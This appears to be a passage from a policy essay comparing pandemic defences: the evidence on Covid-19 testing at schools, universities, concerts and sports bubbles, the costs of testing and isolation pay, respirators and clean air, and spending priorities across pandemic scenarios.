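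Attendance improved less than hoped. Pupils missed 1.8% of school days for Covid-related reasons under the old rule and 1.5% with testing, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 42% of contacts took part, and the rules excluded anyone who lived with an infected person. Some schools paused the scheme because they lacked staff or because officials were worried about the Delta variant. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of British measures, includes two randomised trials that found daily testing no worse than isolation. It rates the evidence as only moderately certain, partly because one modelling study concluded that such schemes could not contain outbreaks.

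Some American universities tested everyone, not just contacts of known cases. At Cornell, undergraduates took a pooled PCR test twice a week. In spring 2021, athletes and members of fraternities and sororities took three tests a week because they had more contact with others. Frazier, Cashore and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, report fewer than 1,044 infections among about 25,000 students and employees during the 2020–21 academic year, or roughly 4%. They helped design the programme, so they are not neutral judges of it. Cornell also used masks, distancing, travel limits and contact tracing.

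Closing the campus might not have been safer. Surveys suggested that many students would return to the area even if all teaching went online. The university could require tests from students it taught in person, but it would have struggled to require them from students who were only renting rooms nearby. In many of the scenarios where campus testing failed, the model also produced a large outbreak among local students studying online.

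A comparison of 18 universities in Connecticut gives weaker support for testing. *COVID-19 Testing and Case Rates and Social Contact Among Residential College Students* (Schultes, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) associates testing twice a week with less transmission, but finds no such benefit from infrequent testing. In autumn 2020, each extra weekly test per student was associated with 0.0014 fewer cases per student per week, or about one fewer case for every 700 tests, and the uncertainty range extends almost to zero. Mobile phone data show that the four universities that tested most also had fewer close contacts on and near campus, so their students may simply have been more careful. However, a university that tests more also finds more of its infections, which hides some of the benefit.

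Duke University stayed open for ten weeks in autumn 2020 without a substantial outbreak. *Implementation of a Pooled Surveillance Testing Program for Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infections* reports that 51% of the infections found there were asymptomatic, so testing only people with symptoms would have missed many of them. Contact tracers linked no transmission to classrooms. Few American colleges tested as widely; in spring 2021, only 287 of 1,849 required all their students to take tests (*COVID-19 Stats*, 2021).

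### Concerts

In December 2020, Revollo, Blanco and colleagues gave antigen tests to 1,047 people outside a concert hall in Barcelona and then chose at random who could go in. *Same-day SARS-CoV-2 antigen test screening* reports no infections eight days later among 465 people who attended, and two among 495 who did not. If attending made no difference, both infections would fall by chance in the group that did not attend about a quarter of the time.

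The trial provides almost no evidence about the test, because all 1,047 people tested negative and nobody was turned away. Testing may still have discouraged people who suspected they were infected from coming. The audience's N95 masks and ventilation that replaced the air 11 to 13 times an hour could also have limited any spread. PCR found a trace of virus in only one person from the concert group, and the researchers could not grow live virus from that sample, which suggests that nobody at the concert was contagious.

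A larger trial, at a Paris concert in May 2021, did let infected people in. Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Prevention of SARS-CoV-2 transmission during a large, live, indoor gathering (SPRING)*, a review of the trial, reports that eight of 3,917 attendees tested positive a week later (0.20%), compared with three of 1,947 people who stayed away (0.15%). Five of the eight were already positive on the day of the concert, so at most three caught the virus there. Attendees took antigen tests up to three days beforehand, and these tests missed ten people whom PCR found positive on the day. Some of the ten may no longer have been contagious, but masks and fresh air probably did much to prevent transmission.

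Pilot events in Liverpool that spring were held without masks or distancing. According to *COVID-19 risk mitigation in reopening mass cultural events*, 12,256 people attended after testing negative within the previous 36 hours. Researchers later found 12 PCR-positive cases, ten of them from two nightclubs. Only 41% of participants returned a follow-up PCR test, so the true number was probably higher. Infections were also rare at the time, at about one person in 1,000 in England.

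*Association between two mass-gathering outdoor events and incidence of SARS-CoV-2 infections* notes that most screened events took place while transmission was low. One outdoor festival in Catalonia, held when transmission was high, admitted 34,518 people over three days, all with negative antigen tests. Yet *Development of a COVID-19 risk assessment model* puts the risk of catching Covid-19 there at 1.25% for each day attended. If 0.4% of the people admitted were infected, as the model assumes, the crowd included about 140 carriers, so no entry test of ordinary sensitivity would have made an event that size safe.

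### Closed sites and the White House

Organisers can avoid much of this problem by keeping people on site once they test negative. In June 2020 the NBA, the American basketball league, tested 302 players and found 16 infected before any team travelled to its closed site at Disney World in Florida. The league then finished its season over 107 days and 172 games with no cases among players, according to *Establishment of the NBA "Bubble" Guidelines* (Zilber, 2023).

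Fortune (2020) puts the cost of the NBA's bubble at $180 million, or about $1 million a game. Each of the 22 teams could bring up to 37 people, so the league spent more than $220,000 per person. That was reasonable for a business facing a $1.5 billion revenue shortfall that would otherwise have been much larger, but a supermarket could not afford to spend that much per worker.

*A Sports Practitioner’s Perspective on the Return to Play* describes how Germany's top two men's football leagues restarted in May 2020 with only two PCR tests a week. Twelve people tested positive before training camp and two more soon afterwards, then nobody for the rest of the season. At the 2021 American college basketball tournament, 28,311 tests on 2,660 people found 15 infections. Eight were in the group that included players and officials, and *Mitigation of COVID-19 at the 2021 National Collegiate Athletic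 Association Men’s Basketball* reports that organisers detected all eight before those people took part in a game.

The White House also relied on frequent tests in 2020, but President Trump largely avoided masks and distancing. That October, Bedford, Logue and colleagues counted at least 50 reported cases among people who worked there or had visited (*Viral genome sequencing places White House COVID-19 outbreak into phylogenetic context*, 2020). Infections are harder to detect in people who still feel well, but the manufacturer had measured the antigen test's accuracy in people within a week of their first symptoms (KFF Health News, *Inside the Flawed White House Testing Scheme That Did Not Protect Trump*).

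Even with a good test, an infectious person would probably have got in eventually. If 200 new visitors arrive each day, 0.1% of them are infectious and the test detects 80% of those, the chance of missing at least one infectious visitor is about 4% on any one day but 98% over 100 days. The size of the resulting outbreak depends on what people do on site. At least seven people who attended one ceremony in the Rose Garden tested positive within a week.

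### What daily testing would cost

Testing 330 million Americans every day at $2 a test would cost about $240 billion a year, or 0.75% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Two dollars is near the bottom of the current price range for antigen strips. In 2020 the US government paid $760 million for 150 million tests, or about $5 each, and at that price the annual cost would be $600 billion.

Labour could cost nearly as much as the tests. In Barcelona, 45 nurses swabbed 1,047 people over about nine hours, or 23 people each. Testing everyone in the United States daily at that rate would take 14 million nurses, so most people would have to test themselves. If a self-test takes five minutes of attention and people's time is worth $20 an hour, daily self-testing would add $200 billion a year.

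Isolation pay is cheaper. If the tests found 100,000 infected people a day and the government paid each of them $150 a day for a week, the payments would total about $38 billion a year. With the 99.93% specificity that Young and colleagues measured, 230,000 uninfected people would also test positive each day. Paying each of them for one day at home while they retest would cost about $13 billion a year, or $90 billion if the specificity were 99.5%.

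With $2 tests and the higher specificity, the total cost is about $490 billion, or 1.5% of GDP. During the shutdowns in the second quarter of 2020, American output was about 9% lower than at the end of 2019. A loss of that size lasting a year would now be worth about $2.9 trillion, so daily testing would pay for itself if it prevented about a sixth of that loss.

However, official closures caused only part of the loss in 2020. Using mobile phone data, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by 60% that spring, and that legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. Most customers stayed away by choice, so tests will bring them back only if they believe a screened shop is safe. Daily testing also makes little economic sense outside an emergency. IFP estimates that respiratory disease costs the US more than $100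 billion a year in lost work and medical care, but the tests alone may cost more than twice that.

Testing only essential workers is far cheaper. If they make up 10% of the population, daily $2 tests would cost $24 billion a year, and testing only the narrowest group, 4.6% of the population, would cost $11 billion. Alternatively, for the full $240 billion, the government could buy everyone in the 10% group a $20 test every day, about the price of a cartridge PCR test in poorer countries.

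More sensitive tests would be worth having. If 50 people work in a power station's control room each day and 0.5% of arrivals are infectious, a test that detects 80% of infectious people leaves a 5% chance each day that at least one gets in. Over 30 days, treating each day as independent, that chance rises to 78%. A test that detects 98% cuts the 30-day figure to 14%. In a highly lethal pandemic, that is still too high to rely on testing alone, and Esvelt would also give these workers respirators.

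Much of the benefit of testing goes to people outside the site, so it also matters who pays. *Impact of university re-opening on total community COVID-19 burden* modelled 20,000 students returning to a city of 500,000. Testing them every five days cut the infections caused by their return by 42%, from 4,036 to 2,351, and about two thirds of the prevented infections were among other residents. The benefit to society as a whole exceeded the cost if a test cost less than $59. A university that counted only its own students' infections would test too little, which is a good argument for a public subsidy.

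### Isolation, access and compulsion

Paying people who would otherwise lose a week's wages by isolating can reduce the cost of each successful isolation. If one person in 1,000 is infected and the test finds 80% of them, it takes 1,250 tests, or $2,500 at $2 each, to find one carrier. If only half of carriers can afford to isolate, each successful isolation costs $5,000. Paying every carrier found $1,050 for the week lowers that to $3,550 if they all then stay at home. Some still won't, but a government that buys tests without paying for isolation wastes much of its spending on the tests.

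People also avoid tests for other reasons. A pupil may not want a positive result to send friends home, a worry that Young and colleagues hoped daily testing would remove. Others dislike the discomfort. Cornell chose a swab from the front of the nose over a more sensitive one from deeper inside because, in its model, better compliance mattered more than sensitivity. People who avoid the test at a screened site don't come in. This protects the site, but those who are infected remain in the city without having been told to isolate.

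False reassurance is a real risk, but it is easy to exaggerate. If a test keeps out 80% of carriers, people inside would need to have about five times as many risky contacts to cancel the benefit. At the 53% sensitivity in the English schools, they would need about twice as many. The risk is therefore much lower at sites that keep their other precautions than at sites that drop them. A pass should also expire quickly, ideally on the same day.

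Testing requirements are harder to make fair. A family of four that buys one $2 test per person every day spends about $2,900 a year, so requiring people to bring a negative result would exclude many poorer families. Free tests at the door remove most of that barrier, but tests may still be scarce early in a pandemic. The NBA barred teams from testing players where this would reduce the supply for health workers, patients with symptoms and other priority groups. The league also arranged free tests for local people. A government could likewise supply hospitals and care homes before offices and concerts.

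How coercive a testing requirement is depends on what people lose by refusing. A music fan misses a concert, but a warehouse worker may lose a job and a child may lose an education. The English trial handled this well because pupils who declined daily tests only had to follow the isolation rule that already applied to everyone. The NBA let players opt out without discipline and excused those at high medical risk, but it cut the pay of anyone who stayed away without a good reason. Under a fair rule for ordinary workplaces, employers would offer people who decline remote work or other duties where possible, and the requirement would end when infections fell. Compulsion is easier to defend in a care home during a deadly outbreak than in an office during a mild one.

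### Privacy and anonymous warnings

Employers who test their staff collect information about employees' health. American medical privacy law mostly binds doctors and insurers, but disability law requires employers to keep test results confidential. Whoever checks passes at the door needs to know only that a person tested negative today, so a pass need not include a medical history or leave a record. Health departments need more information to track outbreaks. In September 2020, officials in Washington, DC, told KFF Health News that the White House did not report its antigen results to them, which left the city less able to follow an outbreak. Sending positive results to the health department, but not to the employer's personnel files, would protect employees' privacy and still give health officials the information they need.

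Esvelt proposes a system that would warn people before an infection reaches them. When two people spend time close together, their phones exchange random codes that change regularly. If one of them later tests positive, that person's phone posts its codes to a public database, which adds encrypted entries for contacts, contacts of contacts and so on. Each phone checks the database against its own log. Its owner might learn that no one is infected among their 27 direct contacts or the 837 people two steps away, but that one of the 776,736 people four steps away is. The owner could then put on a mask or skip a party, without learning who the infected person is.

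The codes would be useless to anyone else until a pandemic began, when phone makers would switch the system on through a software update. People would not have to report their own results, because a user could report anonymously that one of their contacts was infected. Esvelt argues that this would make the system useful even with low uptake, at some risk of false reports. But phones could record a meeting only if both had the system, so with 20% uptake, the phone of a user with 27 close contacts would record about five of them.

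The warnings would be most informative while infections are rare. On day 40 in the imagined city, one resident in 1,000 is infected. If infections were spread evenly and everyone used the system, about 57% of residents would have an infected person among their 837 second-degree contacts, so the warning would be close to a general announcement. When only ten residents were infected, the same warning would reach fewer than 1% of people, and most others could carry on as normal. Real infections cluster among friends and colleagues, which makes the warnings more useful than this estimate implies.

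The system still needs tests to find those first ten people. Its anonymity is also limited, because a person who has met only two people all week and learns that one of them is infected can probably guess which.

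## How the layers trade off against one another and against masks and clean air

Testing doesn't have to bring R below 1 by itself, because its effect multiplies with those of other measures that reduce transmission. If R0 is 4 and testing prevents half of all transmission, R falls to 2. If clean air then prevents half of the rest, R falls to 1 and the outbreak stops growing. Three weaker measures that each prevent 40% of the remaining transmission would instead bring R to about 0.86 (4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

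Suppose four days pass between one infection and the next, so that 40 days contain ten rounds. Starting from one case, the tenth round produces about a million new infections if R is 4, about 1,000 if R is 2 and one if R is 1. A government that relied on testing alone would see the outbreak keep growing and might abandon testing, although the same tests would have stopped the growth in a city with clean air.

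An alarm lowers R only indirectly, by determining when people start using the other measures. They then have to keep using those measures until a vaccine arrives.

### Failures that the layers share

Multiplying the effects of the measures works only if they fail independently. Suppose half of all carriers isolate perfectly after a positive test, and half wear respirators that catch everything they breathe out. If these choices are unrelated, a quarter of carriers do neither, and R falls from 4 to 1. If the same people refuse both tests and respirators, half of carriers do neither and R is 2, so the second measure adds nothing. If those people also spend most of their time with one another, R among them stays close to 4.

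Distrust of the government can weaken testing, isolation, masks and vaccination at once. It affects air filters and ceiling-mounted ultraviolet lamps less, because they work without visitors' cooperation, though the building's owner still has to install them.

A late alarm delays everything developers make from the pathogen's genetic sequence. If the alarm comes two weeks late, tests and vaccines do too, and with a four-day doubling time there are about 11 times as many infections by the time they arrive. Suppose tests and vaccines each have a 30% chance of coming too late to matter. If the two failures were independent, both would happen 9% of the time. If a missed alarm accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points in each case, both happen about 21% of the time. The Bundibugyo outbreak had a shared failure of this kind when the early negative results delayed both patient isolation and vaccine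 work.

The layers also rely on the same workers. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), the RAND study that defines the fast, silent and saturating scenarios, traces how farms depend on fertiliser, fertiliser plants on electricity, power stations on fuel, and fuel companies on transport. Vaccine and test factories need most of these too. Meeting the 100-day vaccine target depends on laboratories and factories staying in operation, so a respirator that keeps a power engineer healthy also helps keep the vaccine on schedule.

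### Respirators and clean air

Respirators, air filters, germicidal light and disinfectant vapours reduce the number of infectious particles that travel from one person's lungs to another's. They fall outside the four-layer scheme because they don't stop anyone from making or releasing a pathogen, reveal that it is spreading, identify carriers or act inside the body. Governments can buy them before anyone has identified the pathogen, or before it exists.

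A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a respirator with a factor of 100 keeps out 99% of them. Snyder-Beattie's four-pillars essay compares five kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | 5–10 cents |
| Disposable N95 | About 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask respirator | About 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
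| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

He prefers the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. If a carrier and a healthy person both wear one with a protection factor of 100 in each direction, the combined factor is 10,000, which he thinks might stop even the most contagious pathogen from spreading through the air. He cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water, hospitals and other critical services running. A stockpile of 30 million respirators could protect most of them, and he thinks the US could build one by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million.

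That budget allows less than $17 per respirator, which is below his price range. He expects prices to fall, and some overseas manufacturers say they already sell for under $5. Patel and colleagues assume $25 each if the government buys over several years and $50 if it has to buy within one, so 30 million respirators would cost $750 million to $1.5 billion. Storage might also cost more than he expects, because he gives a shelf life of more than ten years, while Patel and colleagues give two to five years for filters and five to ten for the masks. Even $1.5 billion is a small amount for a national government, though.

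His other assumptions matter more. People have to wear the respirators properly, which he thinks they would do if infection meant almost certain death. They also need safe places to take them off to eat and sleep. If someone whose respirator has a protection factor of 100 takes it off for 5% of the time they spend near carriers, the effective factor falls to about 17.

Fit varies as well. Elastomeric half-masks had an average protection factor of about 200 in a test of simulated work that Patel and colleagues cite. American regulators credit them with a factor of only 10, because they base the figure on the 5% of users with the worst fit. Many models also have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered, which reduces the combined factor for two wearers from 10,000 to 100. Patel and colleagues know of no major valveless models from before 2020 and have seen no evidence that the US has enough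 of them for its essential workers.

Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. One air change removes or inactivates about 63% of the airborne pathogens in a room within an hour, and three remove about 95%. Filters trap airborne particles that carry pathogens. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages pathogens' genetic material or proteins, and one form, far-UVC, barely penetrates human skin, so it can be used in occupied rooms. Vapours such as triethylene glycol inactivate some pathogens in the air. Snyder-Beattie says American factories already make enough triethylene glycol each year to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously, but he wants more studies of its safety and effectiveness.

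### Masks, air and tests in one equation

Patel and colleagues use a standard model of indoor infection to work out how much protection an essential worker would need against a near-worst-case pathogen. Each carrier sheds 10,000 infectious units an hour, and a single unit is enough to infect someone. The worker spends 100 hours in a crowded space with one carrier for every ten cubic metres of air, and breathes one cubic metre an hour. To keep the average dose at or below one unit,

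inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

If everyone wears a respirator that cuts both the virus they breathe out and the virus they breathe in by a factor of 200, the combined reduction is 40,000-fold, and the room needs 2.5 air changes an hour. Without respirators it would need 100,000 air changes an hour, which is impossible. Providing 2.5 air changes an hour for the country's roughly 16 million most essential workers would take about ten million cheap portable filters, costing $500 million to $1 billion.

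Even then, the worker in this example would inhale one infectious unit on average, which means about a 63% chance of inhaling at least one. Lowering that risk to 1% would take another hundredfold increase in protection. However, most workplaces would be much less dangerous than this one, and Patel and colleagues aimed to keep at least half of the essential workforce working.

The required product is proportional to the share of people in the room who are infectious, so testing people at the door lowers it. If screening keeps out four in five carriers, the product falls from 100,000 to 20,000. With respirators contributing a factor of 40,000, the room then needs only half an air change. The workforce could use two million filters instead of ten million, which saves $800 million at $100 each. But testing 16 million workers every day at $2 a test costs $32 million a day, which uses up the saving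 in 25 days. Filters are the better buy for essential workers, even before counting the risk that no test exists yet.

In places where people can't wear respirators, such as a nursery or a restaurant, clean air and tests have to supply all the protection. They could do that only against a much milder pathogen than this one.

### Defences that nobody has to use

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, an essay by someone who has worked on far-UVC, makes a more general case for such equipment. It argues that prevention and early warning can only delay a terrible pandemic, and that vaccines and drugs will probably come too late because developers have to tailor them to the pathogen. It concludes that the most important defences are those that work against many kinds of pathogen.

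The essay especially favours passive defences, such as filters and far-UVC lamps, because people are lazy and make mistakes. Once enough buildings have them, they could stop an outbreak before anyone knows it has started. They might also deter an attacker who expects the attack to fail.

Its author raises several objections, including that no law of physics rules out developing a vaccine in a day, and that preventing an outbreak is better than defending against one. The author also admits a possible bias towards far-UVC and would move only slightly more money towards broad defences. A commenter found this surprising, given how much more governments already spend on vaccines and drugs.

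Passive defences also have a physical limit. Patel and colleagues expect people to keep infecting one another through direct or close-range contact, however clean the air is. A germicidal lamp on the ceiling has little time to act on breath that travels half a metre from one person to another. The case for passive defences is strongest in places where strangers share air for a long time, such as classrooms and waiting rooms. It doesn't depend entirely on a future catastrophe, because cleaner air could also prevent some colds and flu every winter.

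The support for respirators and clean air comes from a fairly small circle. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the RAND study, later became Coefficient Giving, where Snyder-Beattie works. The study's acknowledgments also include the two researchers whose work much of his essay is based on. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the two sources deserve less weight than two independent ones would.

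### What testing adds

Without tests, a city doesn't know who is infected, so it has to treat every resident as a possible carrier and use respirators and filters to protect everyone. On day 40 in the imagined city, 999 of every 1,000 residents are uninfected. Tests let the city send its respirators and nurses to the districts and care homes where the virus is spreading.

A negative test also allows some contact without a mask. Patients can't wear one at the dentist, and toddlers won't keep one on. Essential workers need tests too, because they take off their respirators at home. In the silent scenario, Patel and colleagues say that these workers might have to wear protective equipment at home and sleep in separate rooms, partly because most people couldn't easily find out whether they were infected. With a frequent, accurate test, many families could live normally.

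Doctors need tests to prescribe antivirals in time, and researchers need them to find out whether the other defences work. Patel and colleagues suggest giving full protection to some isolated military bases but not others, then regularly monitoring ordinary respiratory infections at both, which would require tests.

These are good arguments for having tests as well as respirators, but weaker ones for relying on tests. A test has to exist before it can do any of this, and a false negative matters more when people take their masks off, especially if the disease is very lethal.

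### Five scenarios

The table rates each measure in the three RAND scenarios and in two harder versions of the fast one. It rates prevention by how much it could lower the chance of the outbreak, and alarms by how much useful warning they would add. It rates every other measure by how far it could reduce infections in the first 100 days after somebody recognises the threat, assuming that governments have prepared. The ratings are rough judgements rather than the results of a model.

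| Measure | Fast and lethal | Silent | Persists in the environment | Released at many sites | Missed by existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Alarm | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
| Individual testing | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low at first |
| New vaccines and drugs | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Respirators | High | High | Medium | High if stored locally | High |
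| Clean air | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

In the fast scenario, Patel and colleagues assume that every infected person dies and that infections double every 3.43 days, even though everyone except essential workers stays at home. If the outbreak starts with one case, half of the essential workers are infected by day 79. They take the growth rate from Hubei just after Wuhan locked down. Assuming that growth would continue at that rate is pessimistic, since the lockdown eventually ended Wuhan's epidemic, but they want defences with a margin of safety.

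An alarm rates low here because they expect doctors to recognise such a lethal disease at the first death. A vaccine for everybody comes on day 130, which is too late. They assume rapid point-of-need tests take up to 90 days, also too late, but that laboratories have a specific test within 30. Testing rates medium because only about 430 workers would be infected by then, so laboratory tests and contact tracing could still slow the outbreak considerably. Respirators rate higher because workers could put them on the same day. Clean air helps but can't replace respirators. Prevention rates medium because DNA screening and laboratory safety rules don't prevent spillover from animals.

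In the silent scenario, nobody takes precautions because nobody is ill. Infections double every 1.6 days, and half the country is infected by day 44. The alarm matters most because people won't start using other measures until it is raised. Filters and lamps that are already running would slow the spread before the alarm, but they would not stop close-range infections.

The value of tests depends on how fast the silent pathogen spreads. Suppose the alarm comes when 1% of people are infected. At a doubling time of 1.6 days, half are infected nine days later, or 19 days later if restrictions slow the doubling time to 3.43 days. A test that takes 30 days to become available would miss most of the outbreak, so people would need respirators first. If infections doubled every month instead, reaching half would take more than five months, and tests might become the most useful measure. The medium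 rating is a compromise between these cases. Prevention again helps against laboratory and deliberate releases but not something like HIV, which came from animals.

The main example of a pathogen that persists in the environment is a mirror bacterium. Prevention rates high because nobody has made one, and scientists can still choose not to. Patel and colleagues assume that dying plants and animals would reveal the danger quickly, so an alarm would add little. Individual testing rates low because people would catch the infection mainly from outdoor air rather than from one another. Patel and colleagues also assume that no drugs would be available for at least a year.

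Most people would have to live in shelters. Fans would push filtered air into a well-sealed building to keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so that air leaked out through any gaps instead of in. Anyone who went out would still need a respirator, but filtering exhaled air would no longer help. The combined protection would therefore fall from a factor of 10,000 (100 times 100) to 100, and Snyder-Beattie is less confident that 100 would be enough. Patel and colleagues recommend fully enclosed suits, which they and others have yet to test properly for this purpose.

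A release at many sites leaves less time for alarms and vaccines to help. If a fast outbreak starts with 1,000 infections instead of one, it skips ten doublings, and half of the essential workers are infected about 34 days sooner. Testing becomes harder because every city needs tests at once, whereas South Korea could concentrate its testing on Daegu at first. Entry screening would still protect individual sites, but few would have enough tests. Respirators would work as well as before if they were already in local hospitals and power stations. Supplies from the US Strategic National Stockpile could take too long to arrive, because they go first to states that ask for them, which then distribute them. Air-cleaning equipment would keep working wherever it was already installed. Prevention could make a deliberate release harder to carry out, though probably not for a determined national government.

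Existing hospital panels would probably miss a very unfamiliar pathogen, and the negative results might falsely reassure doctors. Untargeted sequencing is the best way to detect such a pathogen, so the alarm layer rates high. Individual testing is of little use until a new test exists, but then it works as well as in the fast scenario. Vaccine developers lose the same time at the start. Respirators and filters work whatever the pathogen is. Prevention is no easier or harder than for other new pathogens.

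### Is the layer really missing?

The scale of testing during Covid-19 is the best evidence that the testing layer exists. Companies backed by RADx supplied 6.7 billion tests to the American market by the end of 2022, or about 20 for every resident. But most came after the first year, and all were for a virus that scientists had already studied intensively.

In March 2026 the UK Health Security Agency sought a company that could run at least 100,000 PCR tests a day for an unknown "Pathogen X" in the next emergency (*Invitation to Tender for Surge Laboratory Capacity*, 2026). According to the Cabinet Office (2026), five organisations bid, and the government chose Randox, a Northern Irish diagnostics company, on 12 June. The contract, worth £331 million before tax, took effect on 14 August.

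For most of its three years the contract should cost very little, because Randox only has to stay ready to run tests. The tender allowed at most £3 million a year for this, or about four pence per UK resident. The agency expected six months of full operation, at 100,000 tests a day, to cost £456 million, or about £25 a test. This is a sensible way to pay for capacity that nobody needs most of the time, and the full capacity is more than 50 times what the UK could process in March 2020.

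But the contract provides laboratory testing rather than the missing layer, so people have to wait for results. At full capacity it could test each resident about once every 680 days, which is enough for hospitals and contact tracing but not for frequent screening. Randox also has up to ten weeks to prepare. In that time, ten infections doubling every four days would grow to nearly two million if nothing slowed them. The tender lists shortages of key supplies in a pandemic as a risk, and other countries would be trying to buy the same supplies.

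Weak demand between outbreaks is the best evidence on the other side. Lucira had a working home test for both Covid-19 and flu, but it filed for bankruptcy in the same week that American regulators authorised the test. Randox made large profits from government contracts during the pandemic but has not reported a profit in several years, and in July 2026 it was cutting research jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Randox culls R & D jobs amid 'post-Covid realignment' of business* (2026). The UK's surge laboratory therefore belongs to a company that is shrinking its research. The company may still deliver, because running a known PCR test takes different staff from inventing a new one, but a standby fee of £3 million a year won't fund much work on new tests.

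Respirators have the same commercial problem. Patel and colleagues expect that private buyers won't keep enough factories busy, so the government would have to place regular orders. But a government can stockpile respirators today and know they will work against almost any airborne pathogen. To be ready with a new test, it has to maintain people, materials and an approval process, which is harder than maintaining a stockpile of respirators.

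The missing capability is therefore getting a rapid test for a new pathogen into people's hands within a few weeks, which the Bundibugyo response could not do even for a known virus. Laboratory testing is not missing, because it exists on standby in at least one country. Calling factories missing is also misleading, because they have made billions of rapid tests before.

### Where the next dollar would do most

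Most of the disagreement about spending comes from people preparing for different pandemics.

Snyder-Beattie is preparing for a pandemic that could end civilisation, so he would start with respirators. He thinks roughly $1 billion could meet the targets for respirators, protected buildings and early warning by the end of 2027. A $500 million stockpile would cost $50 million a year if it lasted ten years. It would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of losing one year's American GDP by one in 640,000. The stockpile would seem worth buying even if it cost several times his estimate.

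Patel and colleagues would also buy respirators and air filters first. The workers who make and deliver this equipment would get it before anyone else, because everyone else's supply depends on them. Patel and colleagues would then add sequencing of nasal swabs and aircraft waste to detect silent pathogens, at roughly $260 million a year. Kaufman, who worries most about a stealth pandemic, would also spend the next dollar on sequencing, though he thinks a useful system could cost far less. Esvelt's concern about deliberate attackers is another reason to prioritise respirators, clean air and early warning over stockpiled medicines.

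If the assumptions in *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* hold, lamps and filters deserve somewhat more money because they don't depend on how people behave. Evidence is the weak point, so a government should want trials that measure how many infections far-UVC prevents in real buildings before paying to install it across a country.

IFP has in mind pandemics more like Covid-19, in which most people survive and closures and fear cause much of the damage. If one arrives every 50 years, and better tests recover even a quarter of the $395 billion that IFP cites, being ready is worth about $2 billion a year to the US. This depends on an early alarm, a test within weeks and people who isolate. If any one of these fails, most of the benefit could be lost. Under the same assumptions, sick pay for people who test positive might be even better value.

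People who work on natural outbreaks have other priorities. Nuzzo and her co-authors would pay for wider test panels in local clinics. Rosen would fund drugs and vaccines against known virus families before new members of those families appear. Both are probably right about natural outbreaks, but neither approach would protect many people from a fast-spreading pathogen unlike anything in those panels or families.

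A rich country could afford nearly all of this. The respirators, filters and sequencing for the whole American essential workforce would cost about $2 billion in the first year at the higher prices, about as much as testing the whole population daily for three days at $2 a test. A charity with $10 million faces a harder choice. It can't buy a national stockpile, but it could pay for trials of far-UVC or for early work on a test that developers can adapt to new viruses.

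For testing, stockpiling more Covid-19 tests would do little. The money would be better spent keeping an adaptable home test for flu and other common infections on sale every winter, so that its maker still had trained staff and working machines when a new virus appeared. Lucira's bankruptcy suggests that ordinary customers won't pay enough to support this. A US government guarantee to buy 50 million such tests a year at $5 each would cost $250 million, about as much as Patel and colleagues would spend on sequencing.
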